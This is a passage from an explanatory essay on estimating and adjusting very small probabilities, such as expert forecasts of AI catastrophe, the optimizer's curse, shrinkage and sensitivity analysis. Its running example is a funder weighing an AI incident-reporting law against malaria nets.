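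Risk models can use the same design to estimate a policy's effect. In a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute study of AI and biological weapons, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a troubleshooting test. It fell back to 0.4% if there were also safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The experts therefore estimated that those policies would reduce the yearly risk by 1.1 percentage points.

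The invented funder can't copy this directly. Its law would reduce the risk from 5% to 4.995%, and nobody's judgement is precise enough to tell those apart. An expert asked for the risk without the law and with it would say 5% both times, or perhaps 5% and 4%, a difference 200 times the effect in the model. For effects this small, the funder has to ask experts about the steps instead.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

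The institute also put the tournament's questions to several hundred members of the public. Their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'. The institute then showed the same people a list of rare events and their probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them again, this time to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. If the invented funder replaced its 5% baseline risk with 1 in 30 million, the cost per life would rise from $500 to $750 million.

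The test changed both the format and the examples, so it cannot show which mattered more. In a follow-up, the institute removed the rarest examples from the list, and several people then chose the lowest number still on it. Karger said that they might be badly calibrated or might only mean that the risk is very low. With percentages, people can instead give a high number when they mean that the risk is low. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

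Examples can help, though. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American is to die of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the actual figure of roughly 1 in 50,000. One success doesn't prove much, but questions like this have known answers, so researchers can use them to find out which formats work. At the time of the interview, Karger's colleagues had begun a large experiment of this kind, but the institute had not tried the "1 in X" test on experts or superforecasters. They may be less easily swayed than the public, but an effect much smaller than a factor of 600,000 could still matter.

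The format also affects people who only read a probability. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people tend to see a 5% chance as less risky than 1 in 20. It recommends giving numbers in more than one format and advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X. For the invented programme, the organiser could ask how many times in 10 million the law would prevent the catastrophe, then show each expert their answer as a percentage and let them change it. If an expert says 0.1% in one format and 1 in 100,000 in the other, the organiser should record both, because the expert does not have a settled view.

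### What a record on AI progress shows

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Across this and three other questions about AI tests, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, expecting cheaper hydrogen and more carbon capture. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

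According to the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, experts came closer than superforecasters on all four AI tests, though both groups thought each result less likely than not. One of the four was the Olympiad. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, experts had given a 21.4% probability to the score that AI reached, and superforecasters 9.3%. The probabilities were 25% and 7.2% for MMLU, which covers dozens of academic subjects, and 43.5% and 20.1% for QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages.

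Forecasts over shorter periods have sometimes been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasts for 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

These records give good reason to trust AI experts more than superforecasters on how fast AI will improve. That affects the baseline risk, since the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thinks a catastrophe is about five times as likely by 2100 if progress is rapid. But forecasters who are right about benchmarks can still be wrong about whether capable AI would kill everyone, and neither question has much to do with what a reporting law achieves. In the tournament's data, the institute found that the correlations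 between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero.

### Cooke's performance weighting

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to give more weight to experts who judge their own uncertainty accurately. The organiser mixes the real questions with seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows but the experts don't. For a governance project, a seed question might be how many months a particular agency took to issue its first penalty under an earlier law. For every question, real or seed, each expert gives three numbers: a low value with a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value, and a high value with a 5% chance of being too low.

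If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the low value, 45% between low and middle, 45% between middle and high, and 5% above the high value. Call these expected shares p and the shares the expert achieves s. Cooke measures the mismatch over N seed questions as

2N × Σ s × ln(s / p),

where the sum runs over the four ranges. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. (For large N, it comes from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.)

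Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions. The numbers of true answers that fall in the first expert's four ranges are 1, 4, 4 and 1, which gives a mismatch of 0.9 and a calibration score of about 0.83. The second expert's ranges are too narrow, and the numbers are 3, 2, 2 and 3, which gives a mismatch of 15 and a score of about 0.002.

Cooke multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, so that experts can't earn a high weight by answering "between zero and a billion" every time. The product is the expert's weight in the average. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. Narrow ranges can't make up for bad calibration, because information scores usually differ by a factor of a few, while these two calibration scores differ by a factor of about 400.

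Overconfidence is common enough to make the effort worthwhile. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain various measures of AI progress in 2027. On a question about how AI would rank in a programming contest, readers could give a range as wide as 0 to 100, but their ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right.

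For the invented programme, Cooke's method works best for estimating the chances of passage and enforcement, because many past cases can serve as seed questions. It helps much less with the 1% chance that a warning prevents the catastrophe. Knowing how slowly agencies work doesn't show that an expert can judge whether a warning would avert an AI disaster, and no seed question could test that directly. The funder could still use the experts' weights for this estimate, but they would make a guess look better supported than it is.

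### Averaging 1% and one in a million

Suppose the funder asks two experts how likely the law is to prevent the catastrophe, assuming it would happen without the law. One says 1% and the other says one in a million.

The arithmetic mean adds the two probabilities and halves the total, giving 0.5%. The geometric mean of odds starts by turning each probability into odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. So 1% becomes 1/99, and one in a million becomes 1/999,999. The funder multiplies the odds and takes the square root:

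√(1/99 × 1/999,999) ≈ 0.0001,

or about 0.01%. This is one-fiftieth of the arithmetic mean.

The experts have told the funder the same thing whether the probability is set at 0.5% or 0.01%. With 0.5% instead of the original 0.1%, the invented programme saves a life for $100, one-fiftieth of the malaria charity's cost. With 0.01%, it costs about $5,000 per life, which is almost exactly the break-even point.

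The arithmetic mean is the right choice if the funder thinks that one of the experts is correct but has no idea which. There is then a 50% chance that the probability is 1%, so the overall probability cannot be below 0.5%. Averaging the two experts' expected values also gives the same result as using the arithmetic mean of their probabilities. The geometric mean makes more sense if both experts have made noisy estimates of the same odds and are about equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. If both experts learn something that multiplies their odds by ten, the geometric mean of their odds also rises tenfold, so, unlike with the arithmetic mean, it doesn't matter whether the funder combines the answers before or after the news.

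Each rule gives one kind of expert too much influence. If the sceptic says one in a trillion instead of one in a million, the geometric mean drops to about one in ten million, and if the sceptic says zero, it drops to zero. Sceptics hardly affect the arithmetic mean, but one enthusiast can keep it high. If nine experts say practically zero and the tenth says 1%, the mean is 0.1%, which is the number in the programme's model.

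Combining forecasts improves accuracy on ordinary questions. In the tournament, the median of everyone's answers was more accurate than the typical individual by about one standard deviation. With only two experts, though, the median is the same as the arithmetic mean, and there is no comparable record for probabilities near one in a million. The funder should calculate both means and keep the individual answers. If both means are well above break-even, or both well below it, the choice of rule doesn't matter. Otherwise, as in this case, the funder should examine the experts' reasons. Experts who differ by a factor of 10,000 have probably understood the question differently, or one believes in a mechanism that the other rejects, and an average would hide that.

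### Are such probabilities too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) think governments should not use these probabilities at all. They see three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic, and argue that each fails for extinction from AI.

One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases, as car insurers do. But extinction from AI has no comparable cases, and the substitutes people suggest, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether people would lose control of a superintelligent AI. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but only for today's technology,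 which isn't what people are worried about.

A forecaster could also calculate the probability from a theory, but nobody has such a theory for AI. Astronomers can calculate such probabilities for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. The middle half of the estimates from the tournament's AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates too close to zero to distinguish from it on a graph. Averaging doesn't help if most of the forecasters share a bias, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that they do, because people who believe AI is immensely powerful are more likely to go into the field.

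Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, in practice, past accuracy can't be used to tell whether a forecaster habitually overestimates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, but G never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be confident of seeing F outscore G on one standard scoring rule, and around a trillion on another.

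This overstates the difficulty. The numbers are so large because F and G forecast different events, nearly all of them with ordinary probabilities, where the two behave identically. Testing G's low probabilities directly would take far fewer events. If G gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, G's figure is probably too high, because there would be only about a 5% chance of that result if 1% were right. Testing an estimate of one in a million this way would take about 3 million events, and they would still have to be unlike an AI catastrophe. A funder could therefore identify an expert who habitually says 1% when the true probability is far lower, but could not confirm anyone's estimate of one in a million.

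Hickman (2024), who disclosed that she worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for unique or rare events are useful in general and can be useful for policy. A summary published with it adds that these probabilities let people see who keeps making accurate predictions about AI progress. That is a good reason to ask for probabilities, but only on questions that resolve. The host of the podcast Doom Debates accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, which treats a probability as a degree of belief that anybody can have about anything. Narayanan and Kapoor don't deny that probabilities can be used this way, and say they object to how unreliable these particular forecasts are.

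More damagingly, a commenter on the essay pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor also say restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and it is hard to see how they know that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably. Another commenter argued that nobody can say what the risk would be without any safety work, because companies have to make their products controllable to sell them. The invented programme avoids this difficulty because its baseline leaves out only one $2 million campaign and includes everything else companies and governments do.

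Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument to public policy and accept that forecasts may help private decision makers. The hypothetical funder is private, so it can act on a guess. The law will impose costs on companies, so the legislators voting on it owe those companies a better reason than the average of two experts' estimates. They might find one in the essay, which recommends policies that do good even if the risk from AI is negligible. Incident reports could well do good in that case.

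Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests asking experts for two numbers instead of a single probability. One is the strength of the evidence that a catastrophe will happen, and the other is the strength of the evidence that it won't. Suppose a die has a star on one face, two blank faces and three faces you haven't seen. You know that one face in six has a star, so the Belief that a roll will show a star is 1/6. Up to four faces could have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between them is ignorance, which a single probability such as 1/3 would hide.

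An expert on the invented law might see one-in-a-million support for the claim that it would prevent the catastrophe and 90% support for the claim that it wouldn't. Belief is then one in a million and Plausibility is 10%. The break-even value of 0.01% lies between them, so the funder can't tell from this evidence whether the programme beats malaria nets. The funder still needs a single number to calculate an expected value, and its choice from that range will mostly reflect how it treats its ignorance.

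## Adjusting the number for errors in the argument and for selection

Suppose the funder settles on the original figure, a 5 in 10 million chance that the programme makes a difference. That figure depends on an argument about how a reporting law would prevent a catastrophe, and the argument may be wrong. The funder also picked this programme from many proposals because its estimate looked good, and the best-looking estimate of many is usually too high.

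### The chance that the argument is wrong

In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg ask what you should believe after reading a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's authors worked out that figure on the assumption that their own reasoning was sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. If the catastrophe happens, the argument was either sound or unsound, so

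P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Therefore

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A),

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. The report supplies only P(X|A), and the reader has to estimate the rest. Suppose the argument looks very solid, and you put the chance of a serious flaw at one in a thousand. Suppose you also think the catastrophe would be unlikely even then, again one in a thousand. Then

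P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001001.

This is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so if the catastrophe did happen, the likely explanation would be a mistake in the report. The formula also applies when a report calls a catastrophe impossible, because that conclusion also depends on the argument being right.

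The correction matters most for very small probabilities. Adding 0.001 percentage points raises a probability of 10% to only 10.001%, but it doubles a probability of 0.001%.

Arguments probably fail more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a study of MEDLINE, a database of biomedical papers, in which journals had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. The study estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions are due to honest mistakes. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws should be higher still, though it may be lower in physics than in medicine.

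### Theory, model and calculation

To judge whether an argument is sound, Ord and colleagues split it into three parts. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory is Newton's account of gravity, the model says which bodies matter and where they are, and the calculation turns the model into a probability. The theory and the model don't have to be exactly true. They only have to be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. The chance that the whole argument is sound is then

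P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct).

| Part | A historical failure | How it could fail for the invented programme |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody knew that radioactivity heats it | Dangerous AI may cause no smaller incidents that companies could report first |
| Model | The designers of a 1954 nuclear test overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7 and got 15 megatons instead of 4 to 8 | The law may take the place of a stronger one |
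| Calculation | NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric | Somebody may type 0.1 into a spreadsheet where the model needs 0.1% |

Simple calculations go wrong surprisingly often. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Audits of spreadsheets in everyday use found errors in roughly 88%. Ord and colleagues suggest assuming a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake for each simple calculation. Estimates of existential risk have also contained such mistakes, including one in a multiplication by Bostrom and one in a unit conversion by Sempere.

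### Particle colliders

Before physicists switched on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in the US, some people worried that it might produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and haven't destroyed the Moon or the stars. One influential analysis used this reasoning to put the risk below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in that analysis. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk.

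The safety report's argument did turn out to be unsound. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however dangerous such collisions are, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and got a risk of less than one in a trillion per year, so the report's conclusion still held.

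Critics of the Large Hadron Collider, which was about to open when Ord and colleagues wrote, mainly feared black holes. For illustration, they suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of disaster would have to be below 1.5 in 10 million. Ord and colleagues grant that the safety argument has only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The probability of disaster if it is flawed must then be below 0.15%. They say nobody had given a good reason to think it was that low.

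This result is weaker than it first appears, because a flaw in a safety argument doesn't make a collider dangerous. If somebody found a mistake in the argument, the estimated risk would go back to whatever physicists would have believed without it, and that could still be tiny. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what that estimate should be. Their calculation shows that the safety case needed more work, but not how large the risk was.

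One way to strengthen a safety case is to add independent arguments. The physicists who assessed the black holes gave three, all of which would have to fail for a disaster to happen. First, black holes this small should evaporate at once. Second, even if they didn't, they could be dangerous only if they lost their electric charge, which seems incompatible with being stable. Third, if black holes could grow fast enough to threaten the Earth, those made by cosmic rays would long ago have destroyed dense stars that still exist.

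Some people objected that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of any way it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should be kept, the probability is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

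### Why the correction lowers an estimate of benefit

Doubt about the argument for a tiny probability of disaster raises the estimate, because almost any other value would be higher than one in a billion. The probability of making a difference, however, can be zero or negative. If the case for the reporting law is mistaken, the obvious guess is that the law does nothing to prevent the catastrophe, so doubt lowers this estimate towards zero.

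Suppose the funder thinks the theory has a 50% chance of being adequate, the model has a 45% chance of being adequate if the theory is, and the calculation has a 90% chance of being correct. Multiplying these gives about a 20% chance that the argument is sound. The result then depends on what the programme does in the other 80% of cases.

| If the argument is unsound, the programme | Probability of making a difference | Cost per life |
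|---|---|---|
| Cuts the risk by 1 in 10 million anyway | 1.8 in 10 million | About $1,400 |
| Has no effect | 1 in 10 million | $2,500 |
| Raises the risk by 1 in 10 million | 2 in 100 million | $12,500 |

The break-even value is 5 in 100 million, so the programme still beats malaria nets if it cannot do harm. In the last row, the benefit is 0.2 × 5 in 10 million, or 1 in 10 million, and the harm is 0.8 × 1 in 10 million. The net benefit is therefore 2 in 100 million, which is below break-even. The harm is only a fifth of the benefit the group claims, but it is four times as likely. The funder should therefore look hard for ways the law could backfire, such as companies investigating fewer incidents.

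The 20% is itself an unsourced probability. If the programme does nothing when the argument is unsound, it breaks even at 10%, so the funder only has to judge whether its confidence in the argument is above 10%. The discount should cover only the doubts that the experts left out, so that the funder doesn't count the same doubt twice. For example, an expert who gave a 1% chance that a warning prevents the catastrophe may have chosen such a low number because they suspected that warnings don't work.

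GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* calls it unsatisfactory to combine every doubt into one adjusted probability and then act on the result as usual, because people should hesitate more when they distrust the reasoning behind a bet than when they know the odds. A more technical problem is that a flat 20% discount takes off the same proportion whether a group claims to cut the risk by 5 in 10 million or by 5 in 10.

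### The optimizer's curse

The calculation so far assumes that the funder considered only this programme. In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), Smith and Winkler show that the option with the highest estimate is, on average, worth less than its estimate, even if none of the estimates is biased. The highest estimate is likely to belong to an option whose error was in its favour.

In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who picks that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the average disappointment grows to about 2, according to a textbook that Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

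The same thing can happen to a funder of AI governance. Suppose 30 groups apply for $2 million each, and every project would actually cut the risk by 1 in 100 million. That is a fifth of the break-even value, so all 30 are worse than malaria nets. If the groups' estimates are typically too high or too low by a factor of ten, the highest estimate will be about 1 in a million, twice the figure for the invented programme.

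The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. If the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The original paper understated the two disappointments as 0.22 and 0.00 because of an error in its simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a reader alerted them to it.

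The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes the estimate for the chosen option too optimistic, but doesn't mean that the choice was bad. The option with the highest estimate is still the best bet when all the estimates are equally noisy, but it can be the wrong choice when some are much noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagined ten boxes of gold coins. One has a reliable label saying 50. The other nine have labels from 36 to 60, which could be wrong by up to about 20. The box labelled 60 looks best, but each of the nine holds 45 coins, fewer than the reliably labelled box. For a funder, malaria nets are like the box with the reliable label, and AI governance programmes are like the other nine.

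### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior, which describes what you expected before you saw the estimate, and choosing based on the result. This adjustment, which statisticians call shrinkage, usually pulls high estimates down. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued for applying it to estimates about charities.

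One of his examples is BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by their reviews. The site treated each beer as if it had ten extra reviews of 3.66 stars, the average across the list. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scored (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13, or about 3.97. With a hundred five-star reviews it would score 4.88.

Charities don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used the size of the likely error instead. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. If the prior and the error both follow a normal distribution, the adjusted estimate is a weighted average of the original estimate and the middle of the prior. The weight on the estimate is

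s² / (s² + e²),

where s is the spread of the prior and e is the typical error, both measured as standard deviations. Eric Neyman explores what this means in *How much do you believe your results*, where he imagines a government running 2,000 health trials. When the error is as large as the spread, the government should believe 50% of a result, so a treatment that scores 4 is probably worth about 2. When the error is three times the spread, it should believe only 10%.

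If half of Neyman's trials are noisy and half are precise, the noisy half produce nearly all the best raw scores, but after shrinkage the ten top-ranked treatments almost certainly all come from the precise half. Even if the treatments in the noisy trials are better on average by one standard deviation, the top-ranked treatment is still likely to come from the precise half. Similarly, funders who think that speculative projects are better on average may still be unable to tell which ones are good.

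Karnofsky also applied the formula to Pascal's mugging. Take a prior with a middle of 0 and a spread of 1, and a claim that some action is worth X. If the claim is so rough that its error is also X, the adjusted value is

X / (X² + 1).

A claim of 1 is then worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. Past a certain point, the mugger does worse by promising more. Karnofsky contrasts this with the common, cautious-sounding habit of treating a claim of X as 99.99% likely to be wrong. The claim is then still worth 0.0001X, which the mugger can make as large as he likes by increasing X.

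His result depends on the error growing as fast as the claim. If the error stayed at 1, a claim of 1,000 would be adjusted to 500. Neyman reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that nobody knows how noisy each trial is. In his model, the most convincing score is about 2.8, and a higher score makes the reader suspect a bad trial.

### The programme in powers of ten

Estimates of the probability of making a difference can vary by factors of thousands, so it makes sense to measure the spread and the error in powers of ten. Suppose the funder thinks that half of all $2 million governance programmes cut the risk by less than 1 in a billion, and that the spread is one power of ten. Then about two thirds of programmes cut the risk by between 1 in 10 billion and 1 in 100 million, and about one in 22 is above break-even.

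The estimate of 5 in 10 million is 10 to the power −6.3, and the middle of the prior is 10 to the power −9. If the estimate's typical error is also one power of ten, the estimate and the prior each get half the weight. The result is 10 to the power −7.65, or 2.2 in 100 million.

This is the median of the posterior, the probability distribution the funder should hold after combining the two. An expected-value calculation uses the mean, which is higher because the largest possible values pull it up. The mean is the median multiplied by 10 to the power 1.15v, where v = s²e² / (s² + e²). Here v is 0.5, so the mean is 8.4 in 100 million.

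| Typical error in the estimate | Weight on the estimate | Median, in 100 million | Mean, in 100 million | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50 | 50 | $500 |
| One power of ten | 50% | 2.2 | 8.4 | About $3,000 |
| Two powers of ten | 20% | 0.35 | 2.9 | About $9,000 |

The programme is better than malaria nets only if the error is smaller than about 1.35 powers of ten, a factor of 22. The funder has reason to worry that the error is larger, because the two experts' estimates for the last step were 1% and one in a million. These are four powers of ten apart, so each is two powers from their midpoint on a logarithmic scale, one in 10,000.

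The funder should be wary of also applying the 20% discount. If the error of two powers of ten already includes the chance that the argument is mistaken, the discount would count that doubt twice. Every power of ten is positive, so this calculation can't include harm, and the funder still has to subtract any chance that the programme backfires.

### How much depends on the prior

The 1 in a billion and the spread in this example are both placeholders, so the funder's attempt to deal with unsourced numbers has added more of them.

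In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), a former GiveWell analyst objects that shrinkage may work very well for an organisation with records of both its estimates and the measured results, but philanthropists rarely have such records. The analyst calls shrinkage a wrong-way reduction, David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a seemingly simple solution that turns out to be even more troublesome. Karnofsky said that he couldn't usefully state his prior and preferred to give his intuition openly. The analyst replies that anybody who can draw a prior can do the calculation, so Karnofsky was probably describing ordinary critical thinking and shouldn't have called it Bayesian.

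The invented programme shows how serious the problem is. The following results use different priors but keep the same estimate and its error of one power of ten.

| Middle of the prior | Spread, in powers of ten | Mean, in 100 million | Better than malaria nets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 | 2.7 | No |
| 1 in a billion | 0.5 | 0.6 | No |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 8.4 | Yes |
| 1 in a billion | 2 | 120 | Yes |
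| 1 in 100 million | 1 | 27 | Yes |

Widening the spread alone from half a power to two multiplies the answer by 200. With the widest spread, "shrinkage" more than doubles the original estimate of 50 in 100 million, because the calculation gives so much weight to rare, enormous successes. David Barry found a similar sensitivity in a comment on Karnofsky's post. Starting from a charity that saves a life for $100 and ranks in the top 5%, he calculated that a typical charity would need $260 to save a life if charities differ little and $4,500 if they differ a lot.

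Karnofsky argues that people who say they have only a weak prior know more than they admit. Everybody has taken actions and seen some of the results, which gives them a rough idea of how much an action usually achieves. Someone who refuses to choose a prior and takes the estimate at face value is still, in effect, using a strange prior in which every power of ten was equally likely.

A funder can also test a prior by working out what it implies. With a spread of two powers of ten, the average $2 million programme would cut the risk by about 4 in 100,000. More than three quarters of that average would come from programmes that cut the risk by over five percentage points, which is impossible when the baseline risk is 5%. Even without those programmes, the average would be about 180 times as good as malaria nets. Few funders believe that about proposals they haven't read, so most can reject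 this prior. With a spread of one power of ten, the average programme would achieve about a quarter of the break-even value, which is much easier to believe.

Where records exist, they can supply the prior. Researchers at Meta run many experiments on its products, and the company launches the changes that look best. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, use a prior drawn from such data to correct the results for the launched changes. In an earlier version, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warned that these methods are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably even more so after selection. A funder of AI governance could draw a prior from records only for steps that leave them, such as the passage of laws.

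The shape of the prior is also disputed. Replying to Karnofsky, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that people should adjust their estimates but denied that normal or log-normal distributions suit cases like Pascal's mugging. (A log-normal distribution, like the prior used here, is normal when measured in powers of ten.) He added that even health programmes don't quite fit, because some do harm. Karnofsky thought the log-normal was a more reasonable approximation than Ord did, and that most of his own argument didn't depend on it.

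If extreme successes are more common than a normal distribution implies, a very high estimate is more likely to be real. A commenter on *How much do you believe your results* described a prior fitted to more than 20,000 results from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical trials. The distribution had very fat tails (extreme values were fairly common), so effects that were small relative to their error needed heavy shrinkage, while those that were very large relative to their error needed hardly any. In the commenter's example, a study finding that breastfeeding makes people four times richer, with an error of 2, should be shrunk heavily, while a finding of 1% with an error of 0.01% should hardly be shrunk at all. The invented programme's estimate is more like the first study, so fat tails support it less than its proponents might hope.

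Amodei thought the formula was better for showing that a literal estimate is misleading than for calculating a replacement, because people make too many errors when they try to quantify everything they know. Another commenter, Jonah S., replied that charities plausibly differ by many powers of ten and that people relying on intuition often fail to notice such differences. Both points apply to the invented programme. The funder can make the calculation less arbitrary by asking several colleagues for a median and a spread before they read the proposal, then checking whether the programme falls on the same side of break-even under all of their priors.

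## Testing the estimate by varying its inputs

The funder's adjusted figure depends on a prior that nobody can check. Another way to handle doubtful numbers is sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to see how the result changes and whether the decision changes too. Four common methods take anywhere from a minute of arithmetic to an afternoon of programming. The examples below use the group's original figures, without discount or shrinkage, so that the effect of each method is easy to see.

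### One input at a time

The simplest test is to change one input, keep the others fixed and recalculate the result. This shows how the result would change if only that input were wrong. Suppose the funder picks a low and a high value for each probability in the invented programme.

| Input | Low | High | Cost per life, from low to high | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of causing the law | 0.5% | 2% | $1,000 to $250 | 4 |
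| Share of the risk that the law removes | 0.01% | 1% | $5,000 to $50 | 100 |
| Baseline risk | 2% | 10% | $1,250 to $250 | 5 |

Analysts often draw such results as a tornado chart, a set of horizontal bars with the longest at the top. Here the share of the risk would be at the top because it was given the widest range. The model is equally sensitive to all three inputs, since the estimate is a product and doubling any input doubles the result, but a reader of the chart might conclude that it is most sensitive to the share of the risk. If the funder had let the probability of causing the law run from 0.01% to 10%, that input would have been at the top instead.

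The ranges also differ in quality. The 2% and 10% for the baseline risk are an expert panel's forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress, while the funder made up the other four numbers. The chart would show all three bars the same way.

This test is still worth running because it catches mistakes. If doubling an input doesn't double the cost-effectiveness, either the spreadsheet has an error or the model isn't the simple product the group described.

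The method's main weakness is that it changes only one input at a time. Cutting any one input to a fifth of its value raises the cost per life saved to $2,500, which is still lower than for malaria nets, but cutting two inputs to a fifth raises it to $12,500, which is higher.

The statistician Andrea Saltelli has long criticised one-at-a-time tests for this reason. Every combination of three inputs corresponds to a point in a cube, with the group's figures at the centre. The tests all lie on three lines through the centre and never get near the corners, where several inputs are extreme at once. A ball that just touches the cube's faces contains every test and fills 52% of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent ball fills only 0.25% of its cube, so nearly all the combinations lie outside the ball that contains the tests.

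Varying one input at a time is common even for nonlinear models, which it suits poorly because the effects of separate changes might not add up. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), Saltelli and colleagues sorted published studies by field and method. Of 18 papers in economics and finance, 8 varied one input at a time and only 5 did a global sensitivity analysis, which varies all the inputs together. At least 16 of the 18 models were nonlinear.

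Jones's model of how much to spend on reducing AI risk illustrates these tests. He assumes that the risk of extinction over ten years is 1% and that spending could remove at most half of it. With his central figures, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year. He then changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the central assumptions | Best spending, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| Extinction risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
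| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| Spending can remove at most 80% of the risk | 20.8 |
| Spending is less effective | 7.2 |
| Spending is more effective | 12.5 |

Five more tests change the value of a life, the time before the danger arrives and the weight on future people. The best amount to spend stays above 5% of GDP in all eleven tests. The two tests of effectiveness also show why it is worth varying an input in both directions. The best amount falls when spending works badly, because the money buys less safety, and also when it works very well, because a smaller sum is enough.

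A break-even calculation shows that two modest changes to the inputs, made together, can reduce the best amount to spend to zero. The eleven tests therefore don't show that heavy spending is robust, meaning that it remains the right decision across all the inputs considered reasonable.

### Break-even values

The funder can also start from the break-even product of 5 in 100 million and work backwards to each input. With the other two inputs unchanged, the programme breaks even at

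- a 0.1% probability of causing the law,
- a 0.01% cut in the risk, or
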